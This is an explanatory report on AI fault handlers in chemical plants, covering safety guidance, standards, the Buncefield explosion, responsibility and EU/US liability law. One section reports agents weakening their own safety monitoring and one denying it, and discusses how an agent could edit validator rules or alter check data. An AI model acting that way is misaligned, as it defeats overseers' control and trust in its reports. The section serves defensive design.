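| Wording of the guidance | Design that complies | Design that conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" | Honeywell's language model prepares instructions in advance, and experts verify them | Vyas and colleagues' language model chooses the response during a fault |
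| "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" | Schall's system, if an operator decides on each proposal that passes | Gill and colleagues' loop sends accepted actions straight to the plant |
| "Ensure there are failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" | Vyas and colleagues' reactor test switches to a fixed control policy | Gill and colleagues' algorithm sends the last proposal even after a rejection |
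| "Encourage push-based architectures where data is pushed out of the OT network" | An advisory system outside the control network that works on copies of the data | A cloud model with a permanent connection for sending setpoints back |

The sentence on language models is strongly worded, but it is not a ban. It appears in a table of risks, and the reasons given are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. A fixed-rule validator partly addresses this concern because it can stop some false information from becoming an action. But the proposed response still comes from the language model, and the validator may accept a poor one.

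The guidance defines "safety" as physical safety but does not define a "safety decision". The term could cover any response to an overheating reactor, or only the functions that protect people, such as a trip. A practical test is whether the company counts the response as a safeguard in its risk calculation. If the plant meets its risk target without the AI, a small feed cut to avoid a shutdown is mainly a production decision. If the plant needs the AI's feed cut to meet that target, the cut is a safety decision, and a language model should not make it.

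The advice on human involvement is less strict, because it uses the word "limit" rather than "prohibit". CISA and its partners also urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. The Yokkaichi controller could fit this advice because it has fixed limits and operators can switch it off, although nobody approves each move.

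The 2025 joint guidance states that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." This statement means that the AI cannot be blamed, but it does not identify which person is responsible. The agencies tell companies to agree on roles in advance with AI suppliers and others, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

The agencies want companies' failsafes to include thresholds for returning to non-AI control and plans for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. One example is a shutdown of the language model's server, which a company can rehearse.

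### Sending data out and letting commands in

The advice on data flow is the hardest to follow when an AI controls the plant. CISA and its partners prefer designs that move data out "without granting persistent inbound access", because an attacker could use a permanent connection to reach the control system. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. An AI that forecasts maintenance can work with outbound data alone, but one that changes a setpoint has to send commands back into the control system.

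A company could avoid the outside connection by running the model on the plant's own hardware, as Honeywell does. That removes one route for an attacker, but if the model shares the control network, both may fail together. Alternatively, the validator could run inside the control network and request a proposal from an outside model only when needed. It would treat each reply as untrusted and accept only a permitted tag and a number. The outside model would have no standing access, though some information would still enter the network.

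The agencies note that language models typically run on business networks, sometimes with exported plant data, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. They also advise companies to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI. For a stuck cooling valve, that technology could be a programmed feed cut.

### International standards for AI in safety functions

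ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies for this field, published a technical report on the subject in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

1. AI works inside a safety function, for example by deciding when to trip a reactor.
2. AI controls the equipment, and a conventional safety function protects against its mistakes.
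3. Engineers use AI to design a safety function.

The second use is the closest to AI fault handling with a separate safety system. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN, the report is meant to help developers apply AI appropriately by making them aware of its properties, risks and constraints. The report therefore gives a plant company methods to consider, but no certificate that an AI fault handler is safe.

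A successor, TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered its first part, "Requirements", as a new project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance on terminology, methods and system designs, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from BSI, the British standards body. BSI says the scope is unchanged from the original report, and the new text also discusses how security threats can affect safety. The third part contains examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A company planning a project around that time could use the drafts to prepare, but still had to base its safety case on existing standards such as IEC 61511.

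### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan already has more specific advice. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers machine learning in refineries and chemical plants. It reached its second edition in March 2021, and the accompanying examples include one from Yokogawa and JSR, the companies behind the Yokkaichi controller.

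The guidelines do not allow a machine-learning component to carry a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. Below that, they use four AI safety levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. A higher level requires more rigorous development and testing. The level depends on the harm a wrong judgment could cause and on what people do with the AI's output. This is a shortened version of the council's table:

| Worst result of a wrong judgment | AI acts directly | A person confirms the AI's decision | A person decides, using information from the AI |
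|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or at least 100 million yen of direct damage | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Other injuries or at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Very slight injury or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full assessment" means that engineers must either assess the whole safety system under the functional safety standards or change the design. For an accident that could kill someone, adding an operator's approval does not remove this requirement, but adding an independent safety system can, because the company may count its protection when judging how severe the consequences would be. A reliable trip on the reactor could therefore do more to justify AI control than an operator who confirms each action.

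The Liaison Council also distinguishes an independent interlock from an "external safety mechanism", which monitors the AI's output and limits or overrides it. A validator is an external safety mechanism. It can lower the required level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1, but a full assessment is still needed. To qualify, it must run constantly, and the company must develop it using the methods in the functional safety standards. Schall's fixed code might meet this condition with further work. A second language model would be a poor candidate because the council considers it currently difficult to gain reliability by combining several machine-learning components.

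The guidelines predate the current use of language models in plants. They call for a company to show that the training data covers the relevant situations. This is realistic for a controller trained on a simulator of one column, but a company that buys access to a commercial language model usually cannot inspect its training data. Following the guidelines does not establish conformity with IEC 61511, which a plant company would have to meet separately.

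### Keeping the agent away from its own checks

An AI agent that can change its validator's rules can make an unsafe action pass. It might do this without intending harm, for example because a limit prevents it from finishing its task. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it.

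In the reactor example, suppose the operator's response no longer counts and the agent can bypass the safety system. If the agent does so in 1 of 100 cooling failures, the safety system's chance of failing rises from 1% to about 2%. The accident frequency doubles, from once in 1,000 years to about once in 500, even though the safety equipment is as reliable as before.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE, has a longer list of tests for protection layers that addresses this problem. According to the consultancy Primatech, the list includes access security and management of change as well as independence and auditability. For an AI agent, access security means that its account can change only the setpoints it needs. The agent should have no permission to edit validator rules, the twin's settings, alarm limits or the decision record, and no connection that would let it bypass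 a trip. Prompting a language model to leave these things alone isn't enough, because it may not follow the instruction.

Under management of change, a person reviews and tests each new rule before it takes effect. The agent may suggest a change, but it must not approve or install it. CISA and its partners also recommend logging AI activity under a separate identity from people and other machines, which would let investigators see whether the agent had tried to change a check.

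An agent can also weaken a check by changing the data the check uses. If the validator uses a calculated value that Honeywell's system has substituted for a sensor reading, an error in that value could make a dangerous action look safe. The validator should therefore also receive the original reading, and the safety system should use its own sensors, which the agent cannot alter.

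## Responsibility for the failed safeguard at Buncefield, 2005

An AI agent with too much access could disable its own checks, but checks can also fail by accident. On 11 December 2005, an automatic shutdown at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, failed because nobody had fitted a padlock. Petrol overflowed from a storage tank for about 40 minutes before the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people and destroying the premises of 20 businesses. The courts then had to decide how much responsibility lay with the firms that owned, ran, equipped and maintained the site, and with the man who was filling the tank.

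### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron, held the legal duties for this part of the depot. Total ran it from day to day. The control-room operators, known on site as supervisors, chose which tanks received the fuel that arrived by pipeline. On the evening of 10 December they had 8,400 cubic metres of petrol coming into Tank 912, which had room for only 4,971 below its high-level alarm, so they would have to switch to another tank during the night.

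The tank had a gauge, which displayed the level on a screen and triggered three alarms. An independent switch higher up was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Most of the times below come from Steel's High Court judgment on the claims for damages, *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:50 pm | Petrol starts flowing into Tank 912 |
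| About 3:05 am | The gauge sticks at 96% full |
| 3:29 am | The petrol passes the high alarm level, but the alarm depends on the gauge and stays silent |
| 3:34 am | It passes the high-high alarm level, with the same result |
| Shortly before 4 am (estimated from the rate of filling) | It reaches the independent switch, which does nothing |
| 5:20 am | The tank starts to overflow |
| 5:50 am | A tanker driver reports a smell of petrol and a strange white mist |
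| 5:53 am | Pipeline staff at another site increase the flow without warning, and the overflow grows by more than 60% |
| 5:59 am | An operator who has gone outside radios that a tank seems to have split; his colleague diverts the wrong pipeline |
| 6:01 am | The vapour explodes |

If the gauge had worked, the high alarm would have sounded almost two hours before the tank overflowed, giving the operators enough time to respond. A working switch would have stopped the flow more than an hour before the overflow.

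*Buncefield* (2011), the official account of the causes by HSE and the Environment Agency acting together as the Competent Authority, explains that the switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The lowered position was meant for tanks that needed a low-level alarm, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, did not make this clear to Motherwell Control Systems, which installed and tested it. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch could pass its test and then not work afterwards.

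The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, about once a week. Sometimes the operators freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called Motherwell, which never found the cause. The operators logged only some of these failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

### Working to the alarms

The operators relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. According to the gauging system's records, more than 20% of fillings set off a high-level alarm. A petroleum industry standard warns against using such alarms to control routine filling, because they are meant to signal a possible emergency. If the gauge stuck, the alarm an operator was waiting for would not sound.

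Conditions in the control room made it hard for the operators to work any other way. One screen served all the tanks and could show only one fully at a time. That night, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Staff at another site controlled two of the three pipelines, and the operators could not see the flow rates in those two. They worked 12-hour shifts without fixed breaks, and sometimes worked 84 hours in a week. They had put a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were almost full.

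Total gave the operators no procedure for planning and monitoring a filling, and stated in its work instructions that the switch prevented overfilling. The switch had done so in August 2003, when the gauge on another tank stuck while the same two operators were on duty. The level rose about 4 metres, and the switch closed the valve. A report went to head office, which did not respond. The successful shutdown may have made relying on the switch seem safer than it was.

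Having each safeguard thus made it easier to neglect the other. The Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge increased dependence on the switch, and that the switch, which was often out of action, increased dependence on the gauge. The same could happen with an AI fault handler if operators approve proposals because the validator has passed them, and the engineers who write the validator's rules expect operators to catch what the rules miss.

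### Convictions, fines and damages

HSE and the Environment Agency prosecuted five companies and no individuals. The court in St Albans sentenced them on 16 July 2010.

| Company | Role | Outcome | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site | Guilty pleas: failing to protect employees and others; pollution | £3.6 million |
| HOSL | Held the legal duties for the site | Guilty verdict: failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident; guilty plea: pollution | £1.45 million |
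| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring tanks | Guilty pleas: the same two offences as HOSL | £300,000 |
| Motherwell | Installed and tested the switch, maintained the gauge | Guilty verdict: failing to protect people it did not employ | £1,000 |
| TAV | Designed and supplied the switch | Guilty verdict: the same offence as Motherwell | £1,000 |

The figure for Total comes from the trade magazine SHP Online. The amounts in the Competent Authority's appendix add up to only £2.6 million, but SHP Online's higher figure fits better with the combined fines and costs of almost £10 million given in HSE's *Buncefield response*.

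The judge, Mr Justice Calvert-Smith, said the prosecution had not presented cost cutting as a major feature. He put the failings down more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency about safety. TAV was dormant and Motherwell was in liquidation, so the two £1,000 fines probably reflect what the companies could pay and are a poor guide to how much each was to blame. Campaigners and politicians called the penalties lenient, as Creedon reported in *MP calls Buncefield blast fines 'an insult'* (2010).

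The claims in the civil case exceeded £750 million. Total and HOSL admitted that one of them was vicariously liable for the operator's negligence, as his employer would be, but they disagreed about which. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009), the many contracts between Total and Chevron did not settle the question, so the court looked at who had run the site. HOSL had no employees, and its board met for two hours every six months. Total paid, instructed and disciplined the staff, so Steel held it liable. He also found its head office at fault for not providing an adequate system to prevent overfilling.

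Total then tried to recover the money from Chevron and HOSL under indemnity clauses. Steel refused because the clauses did not cover losses from a company's own negligence, and Total lost its appeal in *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Total UK Ltd and Another* (2010). A plant company that buys an AI fault handler should therefore be wary of relying on a supplier's general promise to cover losses.

The prosecutions also prevented investigators from publishing everything they knew about the underlying causes until the criminal case was over, more than four years after the explosion. If several plants used the same faulty validator, a similar delay could leave the others at risk of the same failure.

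### The same roles around an AI fault handler

Neither the investigators nor the courts considered AI. The comparison below is analysis, and the match is closer for some roles than for others.

| Role in an AI fault handler | Nearest party at Buncefield | What they had in their control |
|---|---|---|
| Plant company | HOSL and Total | Procedures, staffing and whether to keep using unreliable equipment |
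| Integrator who wrote the validator's rules | Motherwell, as installer of the switch | Whether the safeguard suited the site and worked after testing |
| Keeper of the digital twin | Motherwell, as maintainer of the gauge | Whether the control room's picture of the tank was accurate |
| Model supplier | TAV | What the buyer knew about the product's weaknesses |
| Operator on shift | The operator who was filling the tank | Monitoring and switching tanks |

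Responsibility is clearest for the plant company, HOSL. The Competent Authority said HOSL could choose how to carry out its duties but could not delegate them, and criticised it for not being an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to question its contractors. For a validator, that means employing someone who understands the rules well enough to challenge the integrator.

The integrator is in a similar position to Motherwell, whose staff had relied on TAV to tell them about the padlock. The Competent Authority thought they should have known better. An integrator could make an equivalent mistake by leaving a validator in test mode after an update, so that it logs unsafe proposals without blocking them. The integrator can catch this by sending a forbidden but harmless command after every update and confirming that the validator blocks it.

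The model supplier is the hardest party to match to one at Buncefield. TAV made the safeguard, whereas a model supplier makes the system that the safeguard is meant to restrain. TAV also knew that its switches went to hazardous sites, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model over the internet may not know that a refinery is using it. The comparison is fairer when a supplier sells a model specifically for plant control, or changes it without telling the buyer, since TAV had failed to tell its customers that a design change made the padlock critical.

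### Moving the decision to an earlier moment

Validation before action can make it easier to work out who is accountable. Suppose a validator accepts a 20% feed cut because its simulation shows the reactor's temperature recovering within the time allowed. The language model chose the cut, but people chose the time limit, supplied the cooling capacity used in the simulation, and decided that a cut of this size did not need an operator's approval. They made these choices before the fault, with time to check drawings and consult colleagues. The key decision is therefore the earlier one about what counts as acceptable. Investigators can trace the action to named people if the decision record identifies the criteria and the company records who set and approved them.

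Steel similarly argued that without written procedures, there is no standard for training, monitoring or disciplining staff. He added that lax habits are most likely to develop in routine work. Acceptance criteria provide such a standard for an AI, and others can criticise them before anything goes wrong. Buncefield had no comparable standard to criticise, because each of the eight operators used the alarms in their own way.

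The argument works only if the validator can stop an action. The 2025 algorithm by Gill and colleagues sends the last proposal to the plant even after a rejection, so the key decision is the fallback rule. A company using this algorithm will name the wrong people as responsible if it names only those who wrote the acceptance criteria and leaves out whoever wrote the fallback rule.

### An incomplete rule, an outdated twin and a hurried approval

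Suppose the AI sends liquid to a unit that has an open bypass, as operators did at Toledo, and no rule forbids it. The records identify the integrator who wrote the rules and the manager who approved them, but neither decided to allow this, because neither thought of it. Investigators then have to decide whether they should have foreseen it. At Buncefield, those responsible clearly should have foreseen the overflow from Tank 912, because it was a central scenario in the site's own safety report, yet nobody had done the risk analysis that Total's rules required. An integrator who overlooks a bypass shown on the piping diagram is similarly at fault. If the accident came from a combination of faults that a competent review would also have missed, it would be unfair to blame the people identified in the records.

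An outdated twin raises a different problem, because the original approval may have been correct. In the fouled-reactor example, the important decision was to keep using the old figure for the cooling capacity. If measurements showing the fouling reached the keeper of the twin, the keeper is responsible. If nobody had the job of sending them, the managers who set up the arrangement are responsible. Such a decision can go unmade, as it did with the gauge at Buncefield. The operators, Motherwell and the managers each knew part of the gauge's history, and nobody chose, on the full facts, to keep relying on it. A plant company could avoid this by giving the twin's settings an expiry date, after which the validator would reject proposals that depended on them until a named engineer had rechecked the settings.

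The record of a hurried approval, like the busy operator's in the ten-minute example, can be misleading. It would show the operator's name, although the company had decided how many units that person covered and how little time they had to respond. The record should therefore also show how long the operator had and which other alarms were active. The company could set a minimum time for a proper assessment and log any faster approval as an automatic acceptance. The people who set the criteria and the staffing would then be responsible for it, unless the operator had enough time and chose not to use it.

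### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. On this view, people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Users of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, which gives them control and therefore responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules during use, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, causing the executive to miss an important meeting.

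Matthias considered having an expert verify each result from software that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejected the idea because the software is meant for places that have no expert and would be unnecessary if every machine could have one. Validation before action partly solves this problem, because experts do their work once, in advance, and code applies it to every proposal. A plant company can then control which of the language model's proposals take effect without having to predict them. But as the incomplete rule shows, this control extends only to hazards that the experts considered or should have considered.

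A language model whose version the company has fixed falls outside Matthias's strict definition because it does not learn while it runs, but this is a weak reply to him because the model's proposals are still hard to predict. A stronger reply is that people control whether to use the machine at all. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but thought that society could not realistically do without such machines. Process plants often do have a realistic alternative. A company that chooses an AI over an interlock that would have dealt with the same fault can be asked to defend that choice.

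Some philosophers argue that AI makes too many people responsible, rather than too few. Buncefield fits this description well, since five companies were guilty and either a working gauge or switch would probably have prevented the explosion. But the number of responsible parties doesn't determine how much blame each deserves.

The law can also compensate victims without settling who was to blame. Total and HOSL accepted that one of them was liable under an old English rule on the escape of dangerous materials, which does not require proof of negligence. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a company might owe damages for an accident caused by an AI that nobody could have foreseen, even though no person deserved blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly divide the responsibility gap into four problems, and propose meaningful human control as the remedy.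 Meaningful control of a fault handler would have to involve more than an approval button.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the nearest person takes too much of the blame. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with complex automation can take the blame for failures they had little control over, protecting the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

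One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the indirect one was wrong. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

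Total's defence in the civil case came close to making the Buncefield operator a crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure. It argued that he knew his job well and that his mind was presumably elsewhere that night, so written procedures would have made no difference. Steel found no evidence that the night was an exception, and noted that Total had not called him or any other supervisor to testify. He wrote that it could be unjust to blame the operator alone.

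Another English judge reached a similar conclusion after a rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers amusement park in 2015. The park's operator had at first suggested human error as the cause. Chambers (2016), in *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited*, rejected this and blamed the lack of a structured system, finding that individual engineers had been doing their best without one.

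These cases partly answer Elish, whose evidence about Three Mile Island comes largely from press coverage. In both, the courts looked beyond the people closest to the accident. But both accidents were serious enough for a full investigation, and the Buncefield investigation took over four years. When an AI's mistake merely trips a plant, the only inquiry may be a short internal one, run by managers who chose the system. They would have less reason to look beyond the operator who approved the action.

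Another reply is that the nearest person is sometimes partly at fault. The Buncefield operator did not look at the screen for Tank 912 until someone reported the overflow, and the court treated this as negligence. Elish also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She objects to blaming people out of proportion to their control, which does not excuse an operator who had time to check a proposal and did not.

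A company that is blamed may also be unable to take responsibility. By the time of the sentencing, the firms that had supplied and installed the switch were dormant or in liquidation. An integrator could likewise close a few years after writing a validator's rules, while the plant was still using them. The plant company should therefore keep its own copy of the rules, the test results and the names of those who approved them. It should also keep enough expertise to take over the integrator's work.

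## Who is liable under European and US law

Several European statutes apply to an AI fault handler. Some set out what suppliers and plant companies must do before an accident, and others determine who pays after one. The United States has no general federal statute on AI in plants, so the main rules are a 1992 workplace safety regulation and each state's liability law.

| Law | Who has duties | When it applies |
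|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI supplier and the company using the AI | From 2 December 2027 for gas, water, heating and electricity supply; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Maker of the machine or safety component | From 20 January 2027 |
| Seveso III Directive | Plant company | Since June 2015 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
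| US process-safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) | Employer | Since 1992 |

The two directives work through national laws, which can differ in detail from one EU country to another.

### When a plant system is high-risk

Most duties under the EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*) apply only to "high-risk" systems. An AI fault handler can be high-risk as a safety component of a product that needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law, such as a pressure vessel. It can also be high-risk as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants and refineries are not on that list, so whether their AI is high-risk usually depends on whether it belongs to a regulated product.

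A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026. A safety function now has to be part of the purpose the supplier states for the system. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience no longer qualifies.

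This change will probably help makers of household appliances more than makers of plant controls, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A controller installed to save steam, like the one at Yokkaichi, could therefore be a safety component if a bad valve setting could overpressure the column. It is less clear whether it would qualify if a failure could only wreck a pump. The general definition includes danger to property, but the clause that keeps optimisers in scope mentions only health and safety.

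The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, which is close to a fault handler. The draft also treats supervising another safety system as a safety function, and it requires the danger from a failure to be more than theoretical. A plant company with a reliable, independent trip could argue that a failure of its AI would lead to lost production but not endanger anyone. That argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it. The Commission's view would not settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

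EU pressure equipment law covers vessels, valves and factory-built assemblies, but not equipment assembled on a user's site under the user's own responsibility. Many chemical units were built this way. If a company later connects an AI to such a unit's control system, it isn't obvious which product the AI is a component of. Under the draft guidelines, add-ons and remote services can be high-risk, but only if they meet all the other conditions. Two plants with identical AI could therefore have different duties because one bought its reactor as a factory-built assembly and the other assembled it on site.

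### Oversight and logs

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of an AI system is its provider and the company that uses it is its deployer. A plant company is both if it builds its own fault handler around a commercial language model and runs it under its own name.

Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, spot abnormal behaviour, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also account for the risk of over-reliance, which the Act calls automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve each action, so supervision can be enough if it suits the risk and the degree of autonomy. But an algorithm that sends its last proposal to the plant after a rejection, as in the mixing-module experiment, would be hard to reconcile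 with the safe-stop requirement.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the plant company, to provide the people who oversee the system. They must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Operators who telephone for permission before stopping an AI, as some did at Yokkaichi, arguably lack that authority in practice, and an operator with several other units in alarm may lack the support. The company must also tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

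The provider must design the system to record events automatically (Article 12). The provider and the deployer must then each keep the logs under their control (Articles 19 and 26, respectively). If the AI runs on the plant's computers, the plant company will control most of the logs. If part of it runs in the supplier's cloud, the plant company and the supplier may each have only some of them.

Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That is too short for a plant, because an injured person generally has three years to bring a product liability claim. A company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before the claim arrived. The logs also contain less than a full decision record, since Article 12 doesn't expressly require them to include the digital twin's settings or the rules in force.

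The July amendments did not change these four articles, but they added pressure on companies that supply models. A provider and its suppliers already had to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and breaking that duty can now lead to a fine. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money goes to public authorities and not to anyone who was hurt.

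### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

The high-risk duties were due to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for AI in the listed uses, including gas supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A supplier that lawfully marketed one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A significant change to the design ends the exemption. A fault handler first sold in July 2028 could therefore still be sold for new plants in 2035 under the exemption. Replacing its language model with a newer one would probably count as a significant change,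 though the text doesn't mention model updates. Suppliers would then have a reason to keep an old language model when a better one was available.

Companies that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is high-risk. Since July they have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Pumps, compressors and other machinery

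A reactor vessel isn't usually a machine, but the pumps, compressors and stirrers around it are. The amendments exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The list of requirements to be copied across covers risk management, logging, human oversight and incident reporting, but it leaves out Article 26. The manufacturer of an AI that protects a compressor will therefore have to make human oversight possible, but the AI Act will not oblige the plant company to assign a trained person to do it. General workplace safety law partly fills this gap, because it still requires employers to provide safe equipment and training. However, the plant company could have different duties for two AI systems on the same unit.

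The Machinery Regulation has some AI rules of its own, which apply from 20 January 2027. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an assessment by an outside body. Certain autonomous control systems must also record their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It is uncertain whether a model that learned during training but no longer changes counts as self-evolving. On a strict reading, fixing the version of a language model would take it out of these rules.

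A plant company can also unintentionally take on the manufacturer's duties for a machine it modifies. This happens, for example, if it connects an AI to an existing compressor in a way the maker didn't plan, and the change creates a hazard that requires new protective measures.

### Seveso III and the plant company

Seveso III (Directive 2012/18/EU) applies to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It places the broadest duty on the plant company, which it calls "the operator", though it doesn't mention AI. The company must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities at any time that it has done so. HOSL was convicted after Buncefield under the British law that implemented an earlier Seveso directive.

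The company also needs a safety management system that covers training, alarm management and changes to the plant. Sites with the largest quantities must write a safety report. Before making a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the company must review these documents and inform the authority. Giving an AI control of a reactor's feed would often be such a modification, particularly if the AI will replace an operator's response that is listed as a safeguard in the safety report.

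This constrains most chemical plants more than the AI Act does. It applies now, whether or not the AI is part of a product, and it doesn't exempt older systems. An inspector can ask why the company believes its validator works, and "the supplier tested it" would probably not be enough.

### Compensation for defective AI

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or first used after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the plant's computers or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

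Several provisions fit an AI fault handler closely:

- A court can take account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.
- If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. This could apply to a validator.
- Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates, or by missing safety updates, while they control the software.
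- If a manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer rebuts this.
- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

The AI Act could affect compensation as well as fines. If the supplier of a high-risk system left out an effective way to stop it, an injured worker might be able to use that breach of the Act to prove that the system was defective.

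Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so a plant company can't claim for its reactor. However, an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to most private property, but not damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes. A neighbour could claim for a van used for both work and family trips, but not for one used only for work.

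The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still governs those claims.

### The US process-safety rule

The US rule on process safety management, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or certain flammable liquids, or with listed toxic and reactive chemicals at or above set amounts. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, enforces it. Like Seveso III, the rule doesn't mention AI and puts the duties on the company that runs the process.

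Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must follow a written management-of-change procedure. The procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must inform and train affected operators before the changed part of the process starts up. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the old part.

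Installing an AI fault handler is clearly a change. Removing the need for an operator's approval or widening the range of setpoints the AI may use is also a change, on a sensible reading. A new version of a language model is harder to classify. Its supplier may call it a routine update, but nobody has a design specification precise enough to show that it will respond to a fault as the old one did. Treating each new version as a change is safer, so a plant company shouldn't accept automatic updates.

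The rule also requires written emergency shutdown procedures that assign responsibility to "qualified operators". An automatic trip is still allowed, but a company could not easily defend procedures that assigned the shutdown to an AI and named no person. Employers must give operators refresher training at least every three years and record how they checked that the operators understood it. They must provide it more often if necessary. Handing routine control to an AI is a good reason to do so, because three years is a long interval for someone who no longer controls the process by hand.

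Breaking the rule can lead to an OSHA penalty, but who compensates the injured depends on state law. States differ on whether software counts as a product for strict liability.

### A fault handler at a chemical plant

Suppose in 2029 a supplier sells a pressurised reactor with a newly designed AI fault handler built in. The AI cuts the feed when cooling fails, and the supplier advertises it as protection against runaway reactions. The fault handler uses another company's language model, and a validator tests each of the model's proposals on a digital twin. The reactor needs a third-party assessment, and the plant is a Seveso site.

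The AI is high-risk, so the supplier must build in the displays and a way to stop the system, and the plant company must assign trained operators with the authority to use them. The plant company keeps most of the logs because the software runs on site.

One night the cooling fails. The twin overestimates the remaining cooling capacity, and the validator accepts a feed cut that is too small. The reactor ruptures, injuring a worker and a neighbour. The amounts below are invented.

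| Loss | Amount | Can the victim claim from the supplier under the directive? | Who else may pay |
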